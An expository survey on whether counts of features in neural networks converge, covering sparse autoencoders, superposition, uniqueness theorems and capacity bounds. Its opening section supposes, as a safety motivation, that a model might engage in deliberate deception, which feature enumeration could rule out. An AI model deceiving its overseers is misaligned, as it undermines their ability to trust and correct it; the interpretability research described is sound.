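# The long tail of features in neural networks and whether feature counts converge

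## Features, sparse dictionaries and what it would mean for a count to converge

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents in its internal activity, such as a passage being in Arabic script or a line of code containing an error. Researchers try to list a network's features by training a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary model that splits the network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had trained one with 16 million entries on OpenAI's model GPT-4. It is an open question whether the number of features found would level off as dictionaries grow, or whether larger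 dictionaries would keep revealing rarer features indefinitely.

The question of whether feature counts converge grew out of a hope about safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested that enumerating all of a model's features would provide a way to argue that certain behaviours, such as deliberate deception, will never occur. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) repeated the idea but called it vague and highly speculative. A full list of features is possible only if the number of features is finite and the available methods can find them all.

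### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. The architecture fixes the length of this vector, called its dimension, d, which may be 512 in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

A single number, or neuron, often appears to track more than one property of the text. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

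Work on dictionaries therefore mostly starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the d-dimensional space of activation vectors. The stock illustration comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to the vector for "queen". On this hypothesis an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum,

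x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_M w_M,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and M is the number of features. On any one token nearly all the fᵢ are zero. M is the quantity in dispute.

The formula allows M to exceed d. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Since a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, some of the feature directions must then overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three features lie in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to each other: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature,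 and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces any negative reading with zero.

| Features present, each at strength 2 | Activation vector | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, the decoder recovers it exactly. If two are present, it recovers each at half its strength. If all three are present, they cancel, and no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input. The scheme works only because features are rare. If each of the three is independently present on 1% of tokens, then exactly one is present on about 2.9% of tokens and two or more on only 0.03%.

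Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In these networks at least, the dimension of the layer does not determine the number of features.

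Researchers disagree about how much superposition explains in full-sized networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that ordinary architectural problems produced the tangled neurons of InceptionV1, the image model that provided much of the early evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If neurons turn out to be the right units, the number of units is already known, and the growth of dictionaries would mostly reflect the extraction method. However, most of the evidence on feature counts comes from dictionaries.

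### The sparse autoencoder

The standard kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network trained to reproduce its input. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders on them. An autoencoder processes each vector x in two steps.

The encoder computes z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where E is a matrix with N rows, and b and c are constant offsets. The result, z, is a list of N numbers, and N is usually much larger than d, the length of x. Each position in z is a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its number is above zero.

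The decoder then computes x̂ = Dz + b. Each latent has its own direction, which is one of the N columns of the matrix D, and these columns together are the dictionary. The output x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the values in z, plus b.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N|).

The reconstruction term on the left is the squared distance between the input and its copy. The sparsity term on the right, known as the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Without this penalty, no single decomposition would be best, because with more directions than dimensions the same vector has infinitely many exact decompositions. Training could also lower the penalty just by making z small and the columns of D long, so researchers have to prevent this by fixing the columns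 at length 1 or including their length in the penalty.

For the three features in the plane, a good dictionary has three latents whose directions are w₁, w₂ and w₃. Given x = (2, 0), the encoder produces z = (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0). With λ = 0.1, the reconstruction error is 0 and the L1 penalty is 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. Training can reduce the loss to 0.1975 by lowering the active latent to 1.95, which raises the reconstruction error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.195. The L1 penalty therefore shrinks every active latent a little, including the correct ones.

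The TopK autoencoder of Gao and colleagues avoids this. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses how many latents may be active. Its loss is the reconstruction term alone.

The number of latents N is the dictionary's width, which the researcher also chooses before training. A dictionary with 16 million latents is therefore not, by itself, evidence of 16 million features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) has separate symbols for the unknown directions the network uses and the directions the dictionary learns. The hope is that each of the network's directions has a close match in the dictionary, but nothing in the loss refers to the network's directions. Much of the literature still calls latents "features", which is harmless unless the goal is to count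 features.

Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of width 512 that had one latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. At width 4,096 there were three: one fired mostly on letters within base64 strings, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. At width 16,384 there were many more. They called this feature splitting. We therefore can't infer from the number of latents whether the network has one base64 feature, three or dozens.

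Two further measurements describe a trained dictionary. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on one token. It equals k in a TopK autoencoder and is typically tens or hundreds out of a width of thousands or millions. The second is the share of dead latents, those that never fire on a large test sample, commonly 10 million tokens. Dead latents can be the majority. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 12 million of the 34 million latents in its largest dictionary, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, were alive.

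The number of live latents depends heavily on training. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their dictionary of 16 million died. The count also depends on the size of the test sample. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens has roughly a 90% chance of staying silent through a sample of 10 million, so it would probably be counted as dead even if it worked correctly.

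### Heavy tails and Zipf's law

Such rare latents would matter little if there were few rare features. Word frequencies show how a distribution can have many rare members. In the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of", the next most common word, occurs 36,411 times, about half as often. This pattern is known as Zipf's law. A word's frequency in a long text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the third most common word typically occurs about a third as often as the first.

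A distribution of this shape has a heavy tail, meaning that frequencies fall so slowly with rank that the rare items together still make up a good part of the whole. If a language had a million words that followed Zipf's law exactly, the ten most common would account for 20% of running text and the 900,000 least common for 16%. The very rarest would turn up about once in 14 million words. If each item were instead half as frequent as the one before, the twentieth would have a frequency of one in a million and the thirtieth one in a billion, so the first thirty items would make up practically the whole distribution.

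A heavy tail of features is usually written as pᵢ ∝ i^-(1+α), where the activation frequency pᵢ is the share of tokens on which the i-th most common feature is active. Zipf's law is the case α = 0, and a larger α means a thinner tail.

Actual texts follow the law only roughly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 English books and found that one of them fits over 40% of the collection. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* reports that in a large body of such books, rare words follow a steeper slope than common ones; in the notation above, α is near 0 for common words and above 1 for rare ones. Similarly, a line fitted to the frequencies of common features may not extend to features nobody has yet seen.

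### Three senses of convergence

A claim that the number of features converges could mean that the count of alive latents levels off as dictionary width grows, that reconstruction error reaches a floor, or that larger dictionaries stop adding new features. Only the third would mean that the catalogue of features is complete. The first two are easy to measure, but neither establishes the third, which is the hardest to observe because somebody has to decide whether a new latent represents a new feature or a piece of an old one.

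The count of alive latents can level off while features remain undiscovered. This would happen if the training recipe killed most of the additional latents, or if the test sample were too short for the rarely active ones to fire.

Conversely, the count of alive latents can grow without limit even when the number of features is fixed. Suppose features 1 and 2 from the three-feature example in the plane occur together in varying proportions, so that the vectors point in every direction between w₁ and w₂. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 must represent each vector with a single latent. Each extra latent can cover a thinner slice of that range and lower the error a little, so the error keeps falling without reaching a floor at any finite width. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 reconstructs everything perfectly by covering the whole space with latents, and is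 "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

Reconstruction error can also flatten out while new features keep appearing, because it is an average over tokens and features in the heavy tail occur too rarely to change it much. If missing a certain feature adds one unit of error whenever it occurs, and it occurs once in 100 million tokens, then omitting a thousand features like it raises a dictionary's average error by only a hundred-thousandth of a unit, which would be invisible on a plot. The error also need not flatten out at zero. The error curves of Gao and colleagues fit much better with a constant term that no increase in width removes. They suggest that one possible source is unstructured noise in the activations, which would put a floor under the error whatever the number of features.

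Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return at unlimited width, though this set need not be finite. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume a finite number of features, M. They derive that wider dictionaries, trained with suitable sparsity, recover more of these features, from most to least common, until the width reaches M and no new ones remain. If feature frequencies have a heavy tail, though, the rarest features could take a very large amount of data to learn. In the imaginary language of a million words, a learner who needed a hundred examples of each word would have to read about 1.4 billion words to get them for the rarest.

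## Whether a network has a definite number of features

Dictionaries can approach the true number of features only if there is such a number. Anthropic's researchers judged their largest dictionaries to be orders of magnitude short of a complete set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that the researchers did not say precisely what a complete set would be. Defining a complete set requires a rule for what counts as one feature, and a reason to think that activations break down into such features in only one way.

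### What counts as one feature

Researchers have used the word "feature" for single neurons, directions in activation space, entries of a sparse dictionary and nodes of a circuit (the part of a network responsible for some behaviour), according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Neurons and dictionary entries are easy to count, but people choose both numbers in advance, so neither is a finding about the network.

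Properties of the input are closer to what people hope to catalogue, but combining them produces too many more. Twenty yes-or-no properties allow about a million combinations, and each combination is itself a property of the input. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Facts about dogs do not settle these questions, so the count has to depend on how the network works.

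*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and changes the model's behaviour when a researcher manipulates it. The causal requirement excludes properties that a researcher can read off the activations but that nothing later in the network uses. A concept may still have more than one feature under this definition. For example, a known direction steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that other structures for refusal may exist, possibly across several layers and components.

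Counting units of computation gives yet another total. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts passes through a loop in some internal procedure. This variable would have a definite function and perhaps its own direction, but a list of input properties would omit it because it would match no property of the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish features that a layer stores linearly from those that a linear decoder can also recover. A layer could store more features linearly than a linear decoder could recover.

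The total also depends on whether we count one layer or the whole network. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionaries on a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so much of what one layer represents remains in the next. Suppose a model has 40 layers with 1,000 features each, and every layer after the first inherits 900 of its features from the layer before. Adding up the layers gives 40,000 features, but counting each feature once gives 1,000 + 39 × 100 = 4,900. To get the lower figure, a researcher needs a rule for when directions at two layers are the same feature. If a feature is spread over several layers, as refusal may be, a dictionary for one layer contains only part of it.

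### Exact reconstruction allows many vocabularies

Even for one layer, and with features defined as directions, good reconstruction doesn't determine how many features there are. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent reconstructs any data perfectly, structured or not. Smith gives a small example of the problem at ordinary widths. In it, a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, and each activation vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, both at strength 1.

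When each picture shows one of three shapes in one of three colours, an autoencoder can reconstruct every picture using six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. It can also use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with only one active. Smith calls the six the "true" ones and warns that an autoencoder with too many latents could memorize the nine combinations. With three attributes of ten values each, the first method would need 30 latents and the second 1,000.

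A preference for small dictionaries doesn't favor the six latents that a person would write down either, because the smallest exact dictionary in this example has only five. Three of its latents stand for a red, a blue and a green circle. The other two have the directions "square minus circle" and "triangle minus circle". A red square is then a red circle plus the change from circle to square. This dictionary also never needs more than two active latents, and circles need only one.

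### Features with infinitely many directions

A continuous feature complicates the count even before anyone trains a dictionary. Olah (2024), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis had combined. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that the network combines them by adding their vectors and expresses intensity by scaling them. He considers the second claim much more important, and a feature with several dimensions can still behave linearly.

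Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a position on a circle. The ray from the origin through each point on the circle acts like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, such as Tuesday at noon. No ray is special, and counting each one as a feature would give what Olah calls "an infinite set of potential features". We could also count the circle as one feature, or its two coordinates as two. Olah suggests that continuity favours treating the circle as a single feature, for example if the network places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. He leaves open whether such a manifold has a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describe it more naturally than any other.

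Language models do use circles of this kind. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped an autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their directions and found groups that traced a circle. When they moved a model's activations along the circle, its answers to modular addition problems, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, changed as predicted. A count of latents would include each member of such a group separately, although the causal evidence is for the circle as a whole.

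Peng and colleagues reply that a finite set of one-dimensional features can produce a manifold, as long as their activations are correlated. They gave an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, the 366 dates of a leap year in the form "month day". They then picked out twelve latents related to months from a dictionary of width 131,072. The activations of these twelve alone were enough to reproduce the curved arrangement of the dates. Eight latents did the same for 374 colours. Curved structure is therefore compatible with a finite count, but the result doesn't show that twelve is the right count for the calendar. The researchers chose the latents by inspection, and every input contained the name of a month, so the twelve may reflect the words as much as any natural division of the year.

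### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith's broader criticism is that even a definite count of directions might leave out much of what a network does. He distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that "some or many features" are directions, from a strong form, which says that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak form well supported. A complete catalogue requires the strong form, and finding more features that are directions does little to establish it, because the weak form predicts them too.

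Smith's main alternative is tacit representation, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as if it knew something without storing that knowledge anywhere as a separate item. His example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it ranks one move above another because of how a 200-move search came out, the reasons for that ranking may not exist at any particular place in the system. A language model might likewise use a collection of circuits and heuristics to get knight moves right, with no direction that represents the rule.

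Olah makes a common argument that many features remain undiscovered. He notes that Claude has information about individual coffee shops in San Francisco, while a dictionary with millions of live latents had features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods, and he infers that at least a hundred times as many features exist. This follows only if each piece of knowledge has its own direction. If some knowledge is tacit, a model's knowledge is a poor guide to how many features it has.

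Smith later wrote in a review of his essay that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". He now thinks any version in which features carry human meanings fails because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he argues, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible, though still doubtful, that directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean. The best mathematical argument for a definite number of features concerns this weaker claim.

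### A theorem that singles out one dictionary

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) states the widespread view that the features an autoencoder finds are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity. Peng and colleagues prove that a unique decomposition nevertheless exists under four idealized assumptions.

1. *Exact linear representation.* Every activation vector is a weighted sum of M feature directions of length 1, with no error and no negative weights.
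2. *Sparsity.* At most K of the M features are active on any input.
3. *Restricted isometry.* There is a constant γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list of weights v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where A is the matrix of feature directions.
4. *Richness.* Take any K features and all the inputs that activate no others. The strengths of the K features on these inputs vary so freely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

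Restricted isometry prevents combinations of up to 2K features from cancelling. The limit is 2K because two descriptions with K active features each can differ in up to 2K features. If their difference were the zero vector, two different descriptions would give the same activation. The three directions at 120° in a plane satisfy the condition for K = 1, with γ about 0.7, because no two of them cancel. They fail it for K = 2 because all three sum to zero.

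Suppose another dictionary also reconstructs every activation exactly and satisfies restricted isometry for its own sparsity, with m latents, at most k of them active on any input. By the theorem, k cannot be smaller than K, however large m is. If m = M and k = K, the other dictionary is the original with its entries in a different order. If m is smaller than M, then k must be at least 2K, so a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many active latents on some input as the original ever needs.

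The proof starts from the fact that a space is never the union of finitely many smaller subspaces. By richness, inputs fill out the K-dimensional space spanned by any K features. The competitor has only finitely many sets of k latents, so one of these sets must cover the whole space, which requires k ≥ K. If k = K and the dictionaries are the same size, each space spanned by K features is also spanned by K of the competitor's latents. When two sets of K features share exactly one feature, their spaces meet only along that feature's line, so the competitor must contain the same line. For smaller competitors, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the latents needed to write it. They show that if k is below 2K, every feature can be paired with a different latent, so the competitor cannot have fewer than M latents. They checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

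A second theorem in the same paper gives a far higher minimum for nearly every choice of feature directions. In those cases, an exact dictionary with m latents, where m is larger than the dimension d, must sometimes use at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M of them at once. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, a dictionary with 90,000 latents would sometimes need at least 411 active. If K were 32, the first theorem would require only 64.

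Peng and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a person who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and considers inventing the word "sidewalktree". In this example, "tree" and "sidewalk" are perpendicular directions, "sidewalktree" points along their sum, and "nosidewalk" points opposite to "sidewalk". The table shows how many latents each dictionary needs for four scenes.

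| Dictionary | Tree alone | Sidewalk alone | Both, equally strong | Both, tree twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree, sidewalk | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| sidewalktree | impossible | impossible | 1 | impossible |
| sidewalktree, nosidewalk | 2 | impossible | 1 | 2 |
| tree, sidewalk, sidewalktree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the invented word "sidewalktree", describing the everyday scene takes one fewer latent, but the other scenes become harder or impossible to describe. A lone tree, for example, has to be described as a sidewalktree with no sidewalk. The smallest dictionary that covers all four scenes contains the ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk".

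The dictionary with all three words can also describe every scene with at most two active latents. Restricted isometry excludes it because "sidewalktree" is a mixture of the other two directions, which gives the same scene several descriptions. Autoencoder training does not impose this condition. If 90% of scenes contain both things equally strongly and the rest contain only one, the three-word dictionary averages 1 active latent per scene and the two-word dictionary averages 1.9. The L1 penalty is also lower with the extra word. If every word has length 1, the penalty for a scene containing both things is 2 with separate words and about 1.41 with "sidewalktree". An autoencoder with spare latents can therefore learn a redundant dictionary even where the theorem identifies a unique one.

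### How well real models fit the assumptions

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that such features exist. They add that a reader might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

The assumption of exact representation has the least support from current evidence. No dictionary trained on a large language model reconstructs the model's activations perfectly, and the error curves of Gao and colleagues suggest that extra width alone would not eliminate the error. Allowing some error removes the guarantee of uniqueness, because a competing dictionary can then use slightly misplaced directions instead of covering each space exactly. For approximate dictionaries, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, the recovery principle, which guarantees recovery of only the most common features.

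Sparsity is more plausible, but nobody knows K, which is the maximum number of active features over all inputs, whereas L0 is usually an average. If one strange passage in a billion activates 200 features, K is at least 200 even if a typical token activates 30. Other uniqueness results depend just as heavily on sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown and identifies the smallest set that explains the data, but it requires a limit on the features per data point and at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the extreme case where almost every input with any active feature has only one.

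Restricted isometry is difficult to check, and so is the related condition that no set of 2K or fewer directions is linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that testing for the latter is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The same paper cites a proof that a TopK autoencoder satisfies this condition if it achieves exact sparsity and zero error, but real autoencoders do not reach zero error. An easier test is to measure the largest overlap between any two directions, which has to stay below a few hundredths when 32 latents are active. This test is too strict to be of much use. Random directions very probably satisfy restricted isometry when there are enough dimensions, but among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair would overlap by about 0.1, which is over the limit. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*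 (2026) calls it "poorly understood" whether trained dictionaries meet the conditions for uniqueness.

Ordinary language does not literally satisfy the richness condition. With 131,072 features and K = 32, there are about 10¹²⁸ sets of features, and the theorem needs inputs for every one of them. Many of these sets are impossible, since a text can't mention a greyhound without mentioning a dog, and no shape in a picture is both a square and a circle. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the theory of unique recovery assumes a particular data-generating process, and it sets out to study what dictionaries do when data violate such assumptions.

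Some violations make a feature's direction ambiguous without changing the number of features. Suppose that "greyhound" is active only when "dog" is. Peng and colleagues show that we can then subtract any multiple of the dog direction from the greyhound direction and compensate by raising the dog activation. If "dog" has strength 3 and "greyhound" strength 1, we can write the same vector as "dog" at strength 4 plus "greyhound minus dog" at strength 1. The greyhound direction is no longer unique, but there are still two features, and each is active on the same inputs as before. In the coloured shapes example, the number of features is also ambiguous. Colours exclude each other, shapes exclude each other and the strengths never vary, so the count can be five, six or nine.

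### What a count is relative to

Anyone reporting a feature count therefore needs to specify the layer, the range of inputs, the permitted error, how many latents may be active at once, and whether a manifold counts as one feature or several. A usable statement would be that at layer 20, on a given collection of web text, no dictionary with fewer than 3 million latents reconstructs the activations to within 1% using at most 64 at a time. Without the limit of 64, a researcher could get almost any count by using a smaller dictionary with more latents active at once, or a larger one with fewer.

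The limit on active latents also suggests how a definite number of features would show up in practice. Let m(k) be the smallest number of latents that reconstruct everything exactly with at most k active. For the coloured shapes, m(1) = 9 and m(2) = 5. Under the assumptions of Peng and colleagues, and counting only dictionaries that satisfy restricted isometry, no dictionary of any size works for k below K, and m(k) is exactly M for k from K to 2K − 1. If there is a true number of features, m(k) would therefore stay constant over a range of k, and no dictionary would work below that range. Researchers could look for this pattern without knowing M or K in advance.

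Smith made a similar point in a discussion of his essay. If the strong hypothesis were true, he said, varying an autoencoder's settings should perhaps produce a "phase change", but in 2024 he knew of no evidence for one, even in toy models. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries with a single smooth formula in width and k, with no sudden change. This counts against a single definite value of K for all tokens. It is weaker evidence against a definite M, because if some tokens activate ten features and others a hundred, averaging over them would smooth out any sudden change.

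## How many features a network of a given size could hold

Nobody can yet measure M, the number of features in a network, but theory can put an upper bound on it. A layer has room for an enormous number of directions. The network also needs weights to compute each feature, and the number of weights sets a much lower limit.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A d-dimensional space can hold far more than d directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose the dot product of any two unit vectors must lie between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the angles between them can range from 84° to 96°, as Luisto (2025) notes in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that the number of such vectors can grow exponentially with d, and later work showed that choosing them at random is enough to find them.

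*Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) gives a short proof. Choose each of a vector's d coordinates to be +1 or −1 by a coin flip, then divide by √d to make the length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d coin flips, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, puts the probability of an overlap above ε below 2e^(−ε²d/2). Since M vectors form about M²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below M²e^(−ε²d/2). This is at most 1 as long as M is no larger than

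e^(ε²d/4),

so a set of that size with no such pair must exist.

Meta's language model Llama-2 70B has d = 8,192. With ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 780 million directions. Halving d to 4,096 reduces the guarantee to 28,000, while doubling ε to 0.2 raises it to more than 10³⁵. With the original d and ε = 0.05, the formula guarantees only 167 directions, even though the space has 8,192 perpendicular ones, so the true maximum can be well above the guarantee. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small the overlaps can be. Once M is much larger than d, some pair of directions must overlap by at least about 1/√d, or 0.011 here.

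### Interference between active features

Small overlaps add up when several features are active on the same token. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate that K active features in d dimensions typically produce interference of about √(K/d) when the directions are random and each feature has strength 1. The table applies this estimate to 10 million features in 8,192 dimensions, with a decoder that counts a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

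| Active features | Typical interference | Chance of misreading one absent feature as present | False readings per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.063 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000000006 |
| 64 | 0.088 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.08 |
| 128 | 0.125 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 320 |

The same layer can therefore hold 10 million readable features if 64 are active at a time, but not if 128 are. Shi and colleagues report that a more elaborate decoder, which searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector, needs a width roughly proportional to K. A single linear map that must work for every combination of K features needs a width that grows nearly as K². In both cases the required width grows only with the logarithm of M, so for a fixed K the number of features can be exponential in d.

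Activations have finite precision, so even a perfect decoder could recover only a finite number of features. If each of the 8,192 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the layer has 2^65,536 possible states. There are about M⁶⁴/64! ways to choose 64 active features from M, and each needs its own state, so M cannot exceed roughly 10³¹⁰, which is far too high a limit to be useful.

### Why computing costs more than storing

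A network's weights have to store how to compute every feature it might need, even though each activation vector only has to distinguish the few features present on one token.

Adler and Shavit (2024) derived a limit from this difference in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In their main example, every input feature is either true or false, and each output feature is the AND of two inputs. For instance, "Python code" and "contains an error" might combine into "error in Python code". The network's architecture is fixed, and its parameters determine which ANDs it computes and in what order.

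A network can assign a fixed set of M′ pairs to its M′ outputs in M′! different orders, and each order is a different function. For one architecture to be able to compute all of these functions, its parameters need at least log₂(M′!) bits for almost every order, and this bound grows as M′ log M′. For 1,000 outputs, the bound is about 8,530 bits, or 8.5 bits per output. It grows at the same rate if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed share of the test inputs, provided that share is less than half.

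In a network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices, the parameter count grows in proportion to d². If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network can compute at most on the order of d²/log d such features. For example, a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could specify the ordering of about 6.3 million outputs. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their limit, computing M′ outputs without error using on the order of √M′ log M′ neurons.

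*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that at first seems to break this limit. It computes the AND of every pair of its M inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are active. Other active inputs disturb this average only a little, because few inputs are active at once. Even when the inputs are in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √M, while the number of outputs is about M²/2.

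The two results are compatible because computing every pair is a single function, so the parameters don't have to record which pairs to compute. The counting argument doesn't apply here because it limits only independent features, meaning those the network has to define separately.

Li and colleagues calculated more exactly how wide a vector has to be for a single layer to read every pairwise AND from it. With 10 million features and 64 active, their approximate formulas give widths between about 13,000 and 21,000, depending on the decision threshold and on how strictly they limit errors. These widths are small compared with the number of pairs, but each pair has its own readout unit, so the layer needs about 50 trillion units.

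Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random weights makes pairwise ANDs readable, so a feature found in the activations may be one the network never uses. They recommend caution about features found by sparse autoencoders for the same reason. An autoencoder's dictionary could in principle list more features than the network uses.

### From one layer to many

Small reading errors can grow as one layer feeds the next. Hänni and colleagues showed that, with added layers to correct these errors, a deep network of width d can imitate circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 8,192, that is about 740,000 features. Adler and Shavit's construction, also multilayer, comes much closer to d² features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to the thresholds that Adler and Shavit apply after each stage, which turn approximate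 values back into true or false. Shi and colleagues respond that exact readout can't by itself explain the differences between the published bounds, because the tasks differ too.

In an appendix, Hänni and colleagues suggest that a layer can probably store and compute with around d² features, and they recommend making dictionaries about that large. Shi and colleagues point out that this is an informal estimate rather than a theorem.

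These results also leave out constants and logarithmic factors that can be enormous. Shi and colleagues work out one such factor, (log₂ M)⁸, in the width needed to compute all pairwise ANDs when the inputs are not in superposition. For a million inputs, this factor is about 25 billion. Giving each pair its own neuron would take 500 billion neurons, so the saving is much smaller than the formula suggests, and it could disappear once the calculation includes the permitted error.

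Training may also fail to find such efficient solutions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. With the usual squared error, the networks learned only half of the functions. They spread their neurons across all 100 only when the researchers penalized large errors more heavily. However, Adler and Shavit report that one of their mechanisms, which routes each output's inputs into a shared set of neurons, was later found in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

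### Bits per parameter

The counting argument gives a number only if we know how many bits a parameter can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies and found about 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels gave 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on the data and the training, but these estimates all fall within a factor of five.

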